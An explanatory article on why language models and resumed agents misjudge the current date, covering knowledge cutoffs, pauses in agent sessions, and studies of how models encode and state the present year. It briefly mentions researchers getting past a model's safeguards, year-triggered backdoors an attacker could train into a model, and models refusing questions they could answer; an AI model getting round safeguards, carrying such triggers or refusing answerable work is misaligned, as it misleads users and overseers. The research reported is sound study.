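# How AI systems misjudge the present when they resume with outdated knowledge

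## What stays fixed when an AI system stops, and what changes before it resumes

A resumed system is an AI model, or an agent that runs on one, that goes back to work after a period without new information. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that ends on some date, and people keep using them for months or years afterward. Agents, which use a language model to carry out computer tasks, may also stop partway through one and continue days or weeks later. In both cases, the system can mistake the last moment it has information about for the present. It may then give last year's date as today's, recommend a product that has a successor, or act on permission it no longer has.

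### What a model consists of

A developer trains a model on data that is mostly text, with images and other material. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the data well. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes two stages in its Transparency Hub: pretraining, in which the model acquires its language abilities from large, diverse datasets, and post-training, in which the company shapes it into an assistant that behaves as intended. The weights then stay fixed, and conversations don't change them. A developer who wants to add newer facts has to train again, and usually releases the result under a new model name.

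A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Developers usually report it as a month, and sometimes they give two dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of product documentation, defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest and most dependable, and puts it at February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. The model was therefore trained on another five months of data, but Anthropic does not call its knowledge of those months reliable. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it shows reliable knowledge of a particular subject, can be earlier still.

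Using a model means sending it text, the prompt. Everything it has to work with at a given moment makes up its context: standing instructions from whoever set up the service (the system prompt), descriptions of any tools, and all the messages so far. From this the model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next:

p(next token | context, weights)

A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. After that, no computation runs for that conversation until the next request arrives.

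The model calculates probabilities from its weights and context, so the same weights and context give the same probabilities in June 2026 and June 2036, apart from small rounding differences between chips. The computer running the model has a clock, but the model receives the time only if a program writes it into the context.

That program is part of the host software, which builds the prompt, runs the tools and can read the clock. Products differ in whether this software passes the date to the model. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the system prompt in its chat apps supplies the current date at the start of every conversation, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 also gives the model's reliable cutoff, the end of January 2026. These prompts do not apply to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, so supplying the date there is the developer's job.

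A tool call is output in a fixed format that asks the host software to do something, such as search the web or run a test. The host software then adds the result to the context. A model that works through many of these rounds towards a goal is an agent. Some agents now work for long stretches. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described genomics research in which Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for over a week. A tool that answers in one second and a tool that answers in three weeks look the same to the model, because either way the result is the next thing in the context. Only a timestamp, or a dated detail in the result, would reveal the delay.

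### Three kinds of dormancy

Even a brand-new model's knowledge is out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the public on September 1, 2026 with data up to June. Claude Opus 3 came out in March 2024 with data up to August 2023, a lag of about half a year. Everyone who uses a language model encounters this lag, and researchers have studied it directly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), for instance, uses prompts that state a month and a weekday and then ask for the current year. Every May has a Sunday, so a prompt that mentions May and Sunday contains no clue to the year, and the model has to answer from its weights.

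A paused agent session has a history of its own as well as training data. The session may stop because a colleague has to approve something or because a service goes down. When it resumes, the agent still has its saved state, which consists of the transcript, its notes and plans, and any permissions, credentials and cached results it had collected. Such records are worth keeping. When Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, files that persisted between attempts improved its performance three times more than they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. But an agent's saved state includes nothing that happened after its last step. Evidence on how agents handle this gap is partial. Researchers have tested whether agents take account of real time that passes between messages, and they call the failure to do so temporal blindness, but these tests don't follow a real job through an interruption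 of several months.

The most extreme case would be a retired model brought back from storage after years. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with the number on offer. Its *Model deprecations* warns customers that requests to a retired model fail. However, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated purpose is to be able to make past models available again. The company will also keep a report on each model's deployment, including an interview with the model.

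The promise does not mention the tools or host software from the model's time, which also become outdated. For example, Anthropic's list of API changes includes the removal of "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. A program from 2024 that still sends this setting would get an error.

So far, Anthropic has only expressed a hope of reviving retired models "at some point." Claude 1.0 has been out of use for almost two years, since November 2024. Claude Opus 3 is the closest thing to a revived model that people can use. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anyone who opens it in October 2026 is using a model whose training data ended more than three years earlier. Anthropic also publishes essays by Opus 3 and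 has considered giving it access to news while it writes them.

Opus 3 never went into storage, however, and Anthropic has not committed to keeping every model out of storage. Claims about a model that returns after ten years on a disk are therefore extrapolated from old models still in service and from experiments on newer ones. We can safely assume that the weights will contain nothing about the intervening years, but it is much harder to predict how such a model would react to a date ten years beyond anything in its data.

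### The dates of one model

Claude Fable 5 is a convenient example because Anthropic has published the relevant dates and an outside event interrupted the model's service soon after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of both the model's training data and its reliable knowledge, and June 9, 2026 as its release date. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

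The table's day counts start from January 31 because Anthropic gives only the month. If the data stopped earlier in January, the gap is up to thirty days longer. The last column is for a hypothetical agent session that stopped when access ended and resumed when access returned.

| Date | Event | Days since the cutoff | Days since the agent's last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2026 | Training data ends | 0 | |
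| June 9, 2026 | Release and first public use | 129 | |
| June 12, 2026 | Access suspended, session stops | 132 | 0 |
| July 1, 2026 | Access restored, session resumes | 151 | 19 |
| June 9, 2027 | Earliest possible retirement | 494 | |

Some customers had used the model in early tests before June 9, when it was less out of date. Nobody put the weights in storage during the suspension. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on June 26, several days before the general public got Fable 5 back. Users of the same underlying model therefore had interruptions of different lengths, although on any given day its training data was equally old for all of them.

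Much changed around the model in those nineteen days. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. A debugging step that Fable 5 handled for an agent on June 11 might therefore have gone to a different model on July 1. The terms of access also changed. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its main subscription plans through June 22. After the suspension, it included the model through July 7, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. A note about costs that the agent saved on June 11 would have been wrong by the time the agent reread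 it.

None of these events is in the weights of Fable 5 or of Claude Opus 5, a later model with a reported cutoff of May 2026. Anthropic therefore put an account of the suspension in Opus 5's system prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the passage, which states that Claude knows of the events "only from this notice". It adds that things may have changed since, and that the model should look for newer information when it can search. This addition is sensible because a notice in a system prompt goes out of date just as training data does.

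### The gap and the pause

The table's gap column gives the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and when someone uses it. The pause column gives the time between an agent's last step before stopping and its first step after resuming.

gap = present date − knowledge cutoff

pause = present date − date of the last step

A system needs the present date to work out either the gap or the pause. It also needs the date its training data ends for the gap, and a dated record of its last action for the pause. It can have one figure without the other. For example, an agent can get the exact length of the pause from host software that reports "19 days since your last message" and still be wrong about the year.

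The gap and the pause also vary independently. A new conversation has a gap but no pause, even if the model has been in storage for years, because the time in storage adds only to the gap. The gap can also shrink while the pause grows, if the session changes models. Suppose an agent on Fable 5 stops on July 1 and resumes on September 1 with Fable 5.1. The pause is 62 days, but the gap has fallen from 151 days to 63, counting the newer model's gap from the end of June. Sometimes a change of model is unavoidable. A session that ran on Claude Opus 4.1 could not continue on that model through Anthropic's API after August 5, 2026, when the company retired it. The old transcript may then contain a statement about the knowledge cutoff that was true of the earlier model but is false of the one now reading it. Anthropic warns of this in a system prompt from when Fable 5 was its newest model, noting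 that users can switch models mid-conversation.

If the host software wrote the date into the system prompt when a session began, that date is behind by at least the length of the pause when the session resumes. Overwriting it can cause an error. Anthropic notes that with Fable 5.1, changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message causes an error on the next request if the change comes before a stored block of the model's reasoning. It is simpler to leave the old date in place and put the new one in a new message, though this relies on the model to use the later of the two dates.

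A system that underestimates the gap makes mistakes about the world in general, such as who holds an office or which version of a program is current, while one that underestimates the pause makes mistakes about its own job, such as whether an approval still stands or whether somebody has edited the file since it stopped. For both the gap and the pause, the question is how much the system can establish from its weights, context and tools, and what it does when it is wrong.

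## How a language model comes to treat a particular year as the present

A model that receives no date can still name a current year, usually one close to the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by five computer scientists at Stanford University, traces where that year comes from, measuring it through the verbs a model chooses and through the year it gives when asked. In models tuned to follow instructions, both measurements land within a year of the point where the tuning data ends, but they have different origins, and a date in the prompt changes one far more easily than the other.

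### Two ways to measure the year

The associative task gives a model the words "In [year] there" and records the probability of each possible next word. English forces a choice here. Someone writing in 2020 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as past tense, and those of "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They pool present and future because "In 2025 there is" could go on to mention an election later that year. The associative current year is the year at which the balance tips:

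associative current year = first year y for which p(past | y) < p(present or future | y)

Suppose, using invented figures, that after "In 2022 there" a model gives "was" a probability of 40%, "were" 22%, "is" 12%, "are" 11% and "will" 8%. The past tense leads the present and future by 62% to 31%. After "In 2023 there" the figures are 25%, 15%, 21%, 17% and 14%, so the present and future lead by 52% to 40%. If the past tense also led in every earlier year, this model's associative current year is 2023. In every base model the researchers tested, these five words together received over 90% of the probability on average.

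The declarative task prompts the model for the current year in ten ways, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." Models without instruction training get unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is". The declarative current year is the average of the years the model names, rounded to a whole number. The spread of the answers matters as much as the average, because the result can be a year the model never named. For example, if seven prompts yield 2023 and three yield 2021, the average is 2022.4 and the declarative current year is 2022.

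The Stanford researchers found a similar switch in tense with six other openings, so the result does not depend on one odd phrase. They also tried twelve sentences with the verb before the year, comparing, for example, "The mood was celebratory in 2019" with "The mood is celebratory in 2019". The likelihood of both versions rose towards the training cutoff and dropped sharply at it. This drop marks the same date as the switch in tense, though it is a somewhat different signal.

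The models' knowledge of events was a much worse guide to the year they treat as the present than their choice of verb tense after a stated year. When the researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", the models preferred the past tense even for events still years away. In another test, the researchers asked for the most recent holder or host of 18 things that change regularly, wording each question three ways. A model that names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, implies a year from 2018 to 2021. Base models, which have had only pretraining, gave the answer that was right at their cutoff for 4% of prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and invented one for the rest. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the time. A model can therefore switch tense at 2023 and still name the champion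 of an earlier year.

### Where the tense comes from

The researchers ran the tense test on 13 base models with training data ending between September 2020 and December 2023. On average, the associative year was 0.85 years from the true cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error to 0.75 years. An existing method, which looks for the month whose version of a text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

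The improvement came mainly from the eight newer models, for which the existing method was off by about four years on average and the associative year by a little over one. For the five models with data ending in 2020, the existing method was off by only six months each time, so using verbs helped little. When the prompt included a month, OLMo2-7B, with data to December 2023, switched tense at January 2029. This miss accounts for more than half of the total error in the monthly results, and without it the average error would be under five months.

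Eight of the 13 models switched tense a year or two before their data ended, four switched in the right year, and only OLMo2-7B switched late. The tense a model uses therefore tends to place the present at or slightly before the knowledge cutoff, which is already months before anyone uses the model.

A sentence about 2015 describes the future if it was written in 2012 and the past if it was written in 2019. Training data contains both kinds. A large web collection from 2023 has years' worth of sentences that describe 2015 as past, but hardly any that describe 2023 that way, and it should have almost none for 2024. The balance must therefore shift from past to future somewhere near the end of the period the collection covers.

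To check this, the researchers used OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data. OLMo2 is pretrained first on a large collection of general web text, then on a smaller, more selective mix. The researchers counted how often "In [year] there" preceded each tense in samples from each stage. In the first stage, the balance between tenses shifted at 2020, and the associative year was 2021 for the 1-billion-weight model and 2022 for the 7-billion-weight model. In the second stage, the balance shifted at 2024, and the models' associative years moved to 2023 and 2024. When the researchers counted years and verbs anywhere in the same sentence, the shift moved from 2017 in the first stage to 2023 in the second. The associative year then stayed the same through the rest of training.

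So the model's verbs follow the text it learned from. A table of word counts shows the same switch at 2024, even though it has no notion of the present. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that the associative year is a belief about today's date.

A model's answers about changing facts tend to fit an earlier year than its verb tenses do, for a related reason. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta with data up to September 2022, thousands of questions. Each question had at least five correct answers between 2000 and 2023, depending on the year. The model's answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers suspect that recent facts appear less often in the training text. LLaMA 2 is now an old model, and newer ones may lag less, but the 4% result for OLMo2 also suggests a lag.

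### Fine-tuning settles the year a model states

Before fine-tuning, OLMo2 did not give consistent answers about the current year. At the end of pretraining, the 1-billion-weight model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and it assigned its chosen year a probability of only 6%. The larger model's answers averaged 2016, with a smaller spread and similar confidence. Neither average matches the December 2023 cutoff or the most frequent year in the pretraining data, 2010.

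The developer then trains the model on example requests with good replies. This is supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. After this step, both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts. The smaller model assigned that year a probability of 60%, and the larger 53%. Later training steps hardly changed this. 2023 was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the examples mention 2023 so often. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the small model again, in one run deleting every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. Nine of the ten prompts still produced a year, and all nine gave 2021. In a comparison run on unaltered data, the answer was 2023, at a probability of 48% instead of 19%. Learning to follow instructions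 was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but the year they agreed on was two years too early.

In eight further runs, the researchers kept all the examples but shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The declarative year shifted by almost the same amount. The model whose data was shifted forward 200 years gave the current year as 2223, although no document from that century exists. It had the same pretraining as the model that answered 1988.

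This is convenient for developers, because a small dataset can set the year a model states. But a company that trains a new base model on fresh text and reuses fine-tuning examples from two years earlier would probably end up with a model that names the older year. The shifted runs suggest this, though the researchers did not test that case.

### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents each token in the prompt as a long list of numbers. Using OLMo2-7B and prompts of the form "In 1950, there", the Stanford researchers searched these numbers for a single direction, meaning one weighted sum, that decides the tense of the continuation. They then ran two prompts, for example with 1950 and 2040, and copied the value along that direction from the 2040 run into the 1950 run, leaving everything else unchanged. If the direction carries the information that decides the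 tense, the model should now continue "In 1950, there" with "will".

They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Several controls support the result:

- A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in 14% of tests, exactly the share in which both years called for the same tense and nothing had to change.
- The same search in a network with random weights never succeeded, so the training had created the direction.
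- Copying from phrases without a number, such as "In summary there", mostly failed.
- Copying from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" succeeded over 90% of the time in several early layers and then faded. Early on, the network seems to treat any year-like number as a year, and only later does it take account of what the number is for.

This direction encodes whether the year in the prompt is past or future. The researchers' causal diagram has variables for that year and for the tense, but none for the current year. As far as these tests show, the present exists in the model only as the boundary between past and future years, so there may be no stored date for an engineer to find and correct.

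For the declarative year, the researchers switched off parts of the network over five layers at a time and watched how the answer changed. In the tense task, switching parts off matters most at the year itself in early layers and at the last word in later ones. In the declarative task, the tokens and layers that mattered differed between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". Often the first token mattered most, whatever it was, probably because models tend to direct spare attention there. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for tense because it comes only from switching parts off and not from copying a value from one run to another. The test could have missed a common pathway.

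*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a reference point in how models compare years. It had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models rated years far from the present as more similar to each other, so that 1600 and 1610 seem closer than 2010 and 2020. In several models, a group of neurons was least active near a recent year and more active on either side. This suggests that the models place years relative to some "now". The main analysis doesn't show which year that is, because it fixed the reference point at 2025. Separate estimates for each model gave 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B switches tense at 2022, so estimates from similarity ratings and verb tense can differ by 12 years even within one model family.

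*Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that four models placed events relative to "now" consistently within about 50 years and less consistently beyond that. This is enough to separate the Second World War from last year, but a resumed system's errors are much smaller, often a year or two.

### Attempts to change the year

Correcting one kind of year may not correct the other if the two have different sources. The Stanford researchers tested this on versions of OLMo2-1B with target years from 1900 to 2250. Their simplest method was a system prompt reading "The current year is [target year]". When fine-tuning had included prompts like this, the declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the associative year matched in only 1.7%. (A second table in the study gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) Without such prompts in fine-tuning, the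 declarative year matched only about half the time, so models have to learn to use a date line.

They also tried the fine-tuning runs with shifted years and two methods of editing weights directly. The first method changes a single fact, here the current year. The second changes many associations at once, here those between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

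| Target | Date in system prompt | Shifted fine-tuning data | Edit of the stated fact | Edit of year and tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
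| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The edits are the clearest evidence for two separate mechanisms. Each edit moved the year it was meant to change to within six years of the target, and usually to the target itself, while the other year stayed between 2020 and 2023. The researchers report each edit only on its own, so we don't know whether both would work in one model.

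The fine-tuning column is harder to interpret. The researchers count 2017 among the targets where the associative year came within three years, but that model ended up at 2020, as did the models for 1988, 2005 and 2008, so it had not moved towards its target. Fine-tuning towards future years did have some effect, but the year in which a model switches tense doesn't show how confused its verbs had become. The study measures this confusion by averaging −log p(correct tense) over all years from 1900 to 2250, where "correct" means correct for the target year. With natural logarithms, a perfect model scores 0 and one that gives both tenses equal odds scores 0.69. The model for 2058 scored 1.52, which is worse than equal odds, while the edits of year and tense scored 0.10 or less.

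The 1.7% success rate is weaker evidence against prompting than it appears, at least for resumed systems. The small model's associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so a target of 1910 or 2200 could not succeed. But a resumed model would never need to treat 1910 as the present. For OLMo2, the realistic targets are the few years after 2023, which make up a tiny part of the 351. The only one in the table is 2029, and there the associative year did reach the target. Its score was a poor 0.91, so I would not rely on that result, but the 1.7% rate is still little evidence about gaps of one to five years.

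Larger and newer models gave mixed results. The researchers repeated the prompting test, without further training, on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The table shows how often each year exactly matched the target.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
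| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Prompting did not reliably shift both the declarative and the associative year in any model, and model size was a poor predictor of whether they shifted. Qwen3.5 9B took every date in the prompt as the current year but almost never changed its verbs to match. Still, Qwen3.5 27B matched 53.3% of targets across three and a half centuries, compared with 1.7% for OLMo2-1B. In two of the small models, the associative year shifted more often than the declarative one. The results support the claim that the two years can differ. They don't show that a prompt cannot change the verbs a much larger model uses, and the study includes none of the leading commercial models of 2026.

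### How far a date in the prompt reaches

A model that accepts a date should adjust not only its verbs but also its facts and what it infers from them. Models have handled simple cases for some time. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) shows Llama 3.1 8B changing its answer about who is US president according to the date it receives. Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five dated examples to their questions, and LLaMA 2's score on answers for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4 out of 100. Fine-tuning on answers for that year, with no date in the prompt, brought the score to 27.9. The newer answers were already in the weights, but the model did not use them by default.

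Models told to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff may adjust their answers to direct questions but miss the cutoff's indirect effects. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The models changed their answers accordingly 82.5% of the time on direct questions about facts, and 70.0% of the time on word meanings, such as "TikTok" as the sound of a clock before the app existed. The rate fell to 19.2% when the cutoff affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told to assume a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that postponed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

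Models trained to reason before answering did better on these last questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at or below about 20%. This is a good sign for current systems, since most of them reason at length. But simply telling a model to reason may make its answers worse. When Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on such questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brings up events the model should ignore.

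Asai and colleagues improved results with a more specific request, which had the model state its assumed cutoff in a short sentence, recall relevant facts with their years, and then answer. On questions about whether 900 historical events had happened, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. It still failed on about one question in ten, although the researchers had kept only events that the model could date correctly.

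The percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same instruction and the same measure of success, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the consequence questions in the 2025 paper and 56.7% in the 2026 paper, which excluded questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff. The models in these experiments had to ignore information from their training, whereas a resumed system has to allow for information missing from its training. I expect the same weakness in both cases, with the date affecting the direct answer but no longer affecting the reasoning a few steps later, but these experiments tested only the first case.

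### Does the associative year affect what a model does?

A model that switches from past to future tense at 2023 could write that a conference "will take place" when it ended two years ago. An agent that reads this in its own draft could then plan as if the conference were still to come.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures only which year a model names and which verb it prefers, so it does not test any of this. It mentions refusals over a mistaken cutoff, and hidden behaviours that an attacker can train into a model and trigger with a particular year, as reasons the subject matters. The tense prompts are also only a few words long. An agent at work has a context full of timestamps, file dates and earlier messages, which may affect its choice of verb more than habits from pretraining do. The study dates from August 2026, and no one seems to have published a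 reply or a replication yet.

The edit of year and tense offers a way to test this. The edited model still gives the year as 2023 but chooses verb tenses as if it were 2041, and it otherwise differs little from the unedited model. Someone could give both models the same tasks in which the date matters, such as deciding whether a deadline has passed or which release of a program to install. If their choices matched, the associative year would affect little besides grammar. If they differed, putting the correct date in the system prompt would fix only part of the problem.

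## Where a model's knowledge ends, and how it can estimate today's date

A model that isn't told the date can estimate it by working out when its knowledge ends and adding the time that has probably passed since. The first step is uncertain because a model's knowledge ends at different dates for different subjects, and models often misstate their own cutoff. The second step depends on how long developers take to release a model and how long people then use it.

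### Which version of a text a model matches best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff because a single reported date can mislead. In the paper's example, someone asks a model for tax advice. The model's developer reports a cutoff of 2023, but the tax rules it learned are from 2022. For a source that changes over time, such as Wikipedia, the paper defines the effective cutoff as the date of the version the model matches most closely.

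They measure the match with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. If one version of an article appeared many times in a model's training, the model should have a lower perplexity on that version than on later ones.

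The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is sometimes broad, so it is better to treat the result as a period than as an exact month. Using only 100 articles gave the same answer, and model size made little difference.

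For some models, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The Pile, a public collection of training text, includes a copy from March 2020, and models trained on the Pile best matched articles from that month. RedPajama's training data includes a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched articles from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. The first is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that saves large parts of the web at intervals, and a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. The second is that the software developers use to delete repeated documents can miss copies that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers.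 An old article can therefore enter the training data many times, while the newest version enters once.

A comparison between two versions of Pythia, a model family trained on the Pile, supports this account. The Pile deliberately includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. For the version of Pythia trained without the repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared, and the best match moved to an earlier date. Researchers could check such causes only because the training data was public. In the Allen Institute for AI's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone notes that the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those findings.

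A model can match the 2019 wording of an article and still contain information about events in 2022, so a low point in perplexity does not necessarily mark where its knowledge ends. This is probably why all 13 of the method's estimates in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* were too early.

The method works better on texts that don't change after publication. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 500 New York Times articles from each month, and perplexity rose in early 2020 for the models whose web data ended then. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger check in *DATEDGPT*, because they trained twelve small models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They selected pages by crawl date, so a page from the 1990s could still appear in the data for 2015, but nothing from after the cutoff could. On news headlines about listed companies, the 2020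 model's perplexity fell until around 2020 and then rose steadily. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This confirms the method for dated news, to within a year or so, but doesn't test it on Wikipedia, where the largest errors occurred.

### Locating the cutoff with questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use only a model's answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have worked out before the event. One example is "Who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024?" They rejected questions that can be answered without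 news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

Each model receives the questions with instructions not to speculate and to admit when it does not know. A second language model compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops, using an algorithm called PELT. It divides the sequence into segments so as to minimise

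Σ (cost of each segment) + penalty × (number of boundaries)

The algorithm places boundaries so that the scores in each segment stay close to their average. It also applies a penalty for each boundary, since it could otherwise keep adding them to fit random variation. A boundary is therefore worthwhile only where the average shifts, and the algorithm can find several boundaries or none.

The table gives nine of the 35 models. The last column lists every boundary the algorithm found.

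| Model | Cutoff the developer reports | Cutoff the model states | Boundaries in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
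| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

The result is clearest for Grok-4, which averaged about 1.7 points out of 2 until late 2024, when its scores fell and the share of questions it refused rose from 6.5% to 77%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 points before its boundary, which came ten months earlier than its reported cutoff.

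For 23 models, the study gives both a reported cutoff and at least one boundary. The last boundary came before the reported cutoff for 17 of them, in the same month for three, and later for three. The median gap was three months before the reported cutoff. The size of the gap depends partly on which reported date is used. Claude Sonnet 4's last boundary is one month before the benchmark's cutoff of January 2025, but three months before March 2025, which Anthropic gives as the end of the model's training data.

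Reported cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated date, for example because the developer bases that date only on pretraining and later collects human ratings of the model's answers. Those ratings can contain newer facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second boundary, seven months after its reported cutoff, fits that description.

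Many models also have an earlier boundary. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the boundaries mark separate training phases, so Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, may have had a first round of pretraining on data up to early 2023 and a more selective update later. However, 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a boundary in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may get harder after that point, though Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no drop there. Another possible explanation is that many developers share a source of web text that has less news after early 2023.

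Refusals also complicate the results, because a model may refuse questions about events it saw in training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions even in the period it knew best, and 95% after its last boundary. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of world events from 2015 to 2025, found unusually many refusals by the model Sabiá-3 for events before its reported cutoff. The last boundary in a model's answers may therefore show where fine-tuning taught it to stop answering.

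### Models usually state a cutoff that is too early

Asking a model for its cutoff is less reliable than testing what it knows. When asked, 17 of the same 23 models named a date earlier than the one their developer reports. Six, including four made by Meta, named the reported date, and none named a later one. The median error was nine months, and the two GPT-OSS models were off by 34 months.

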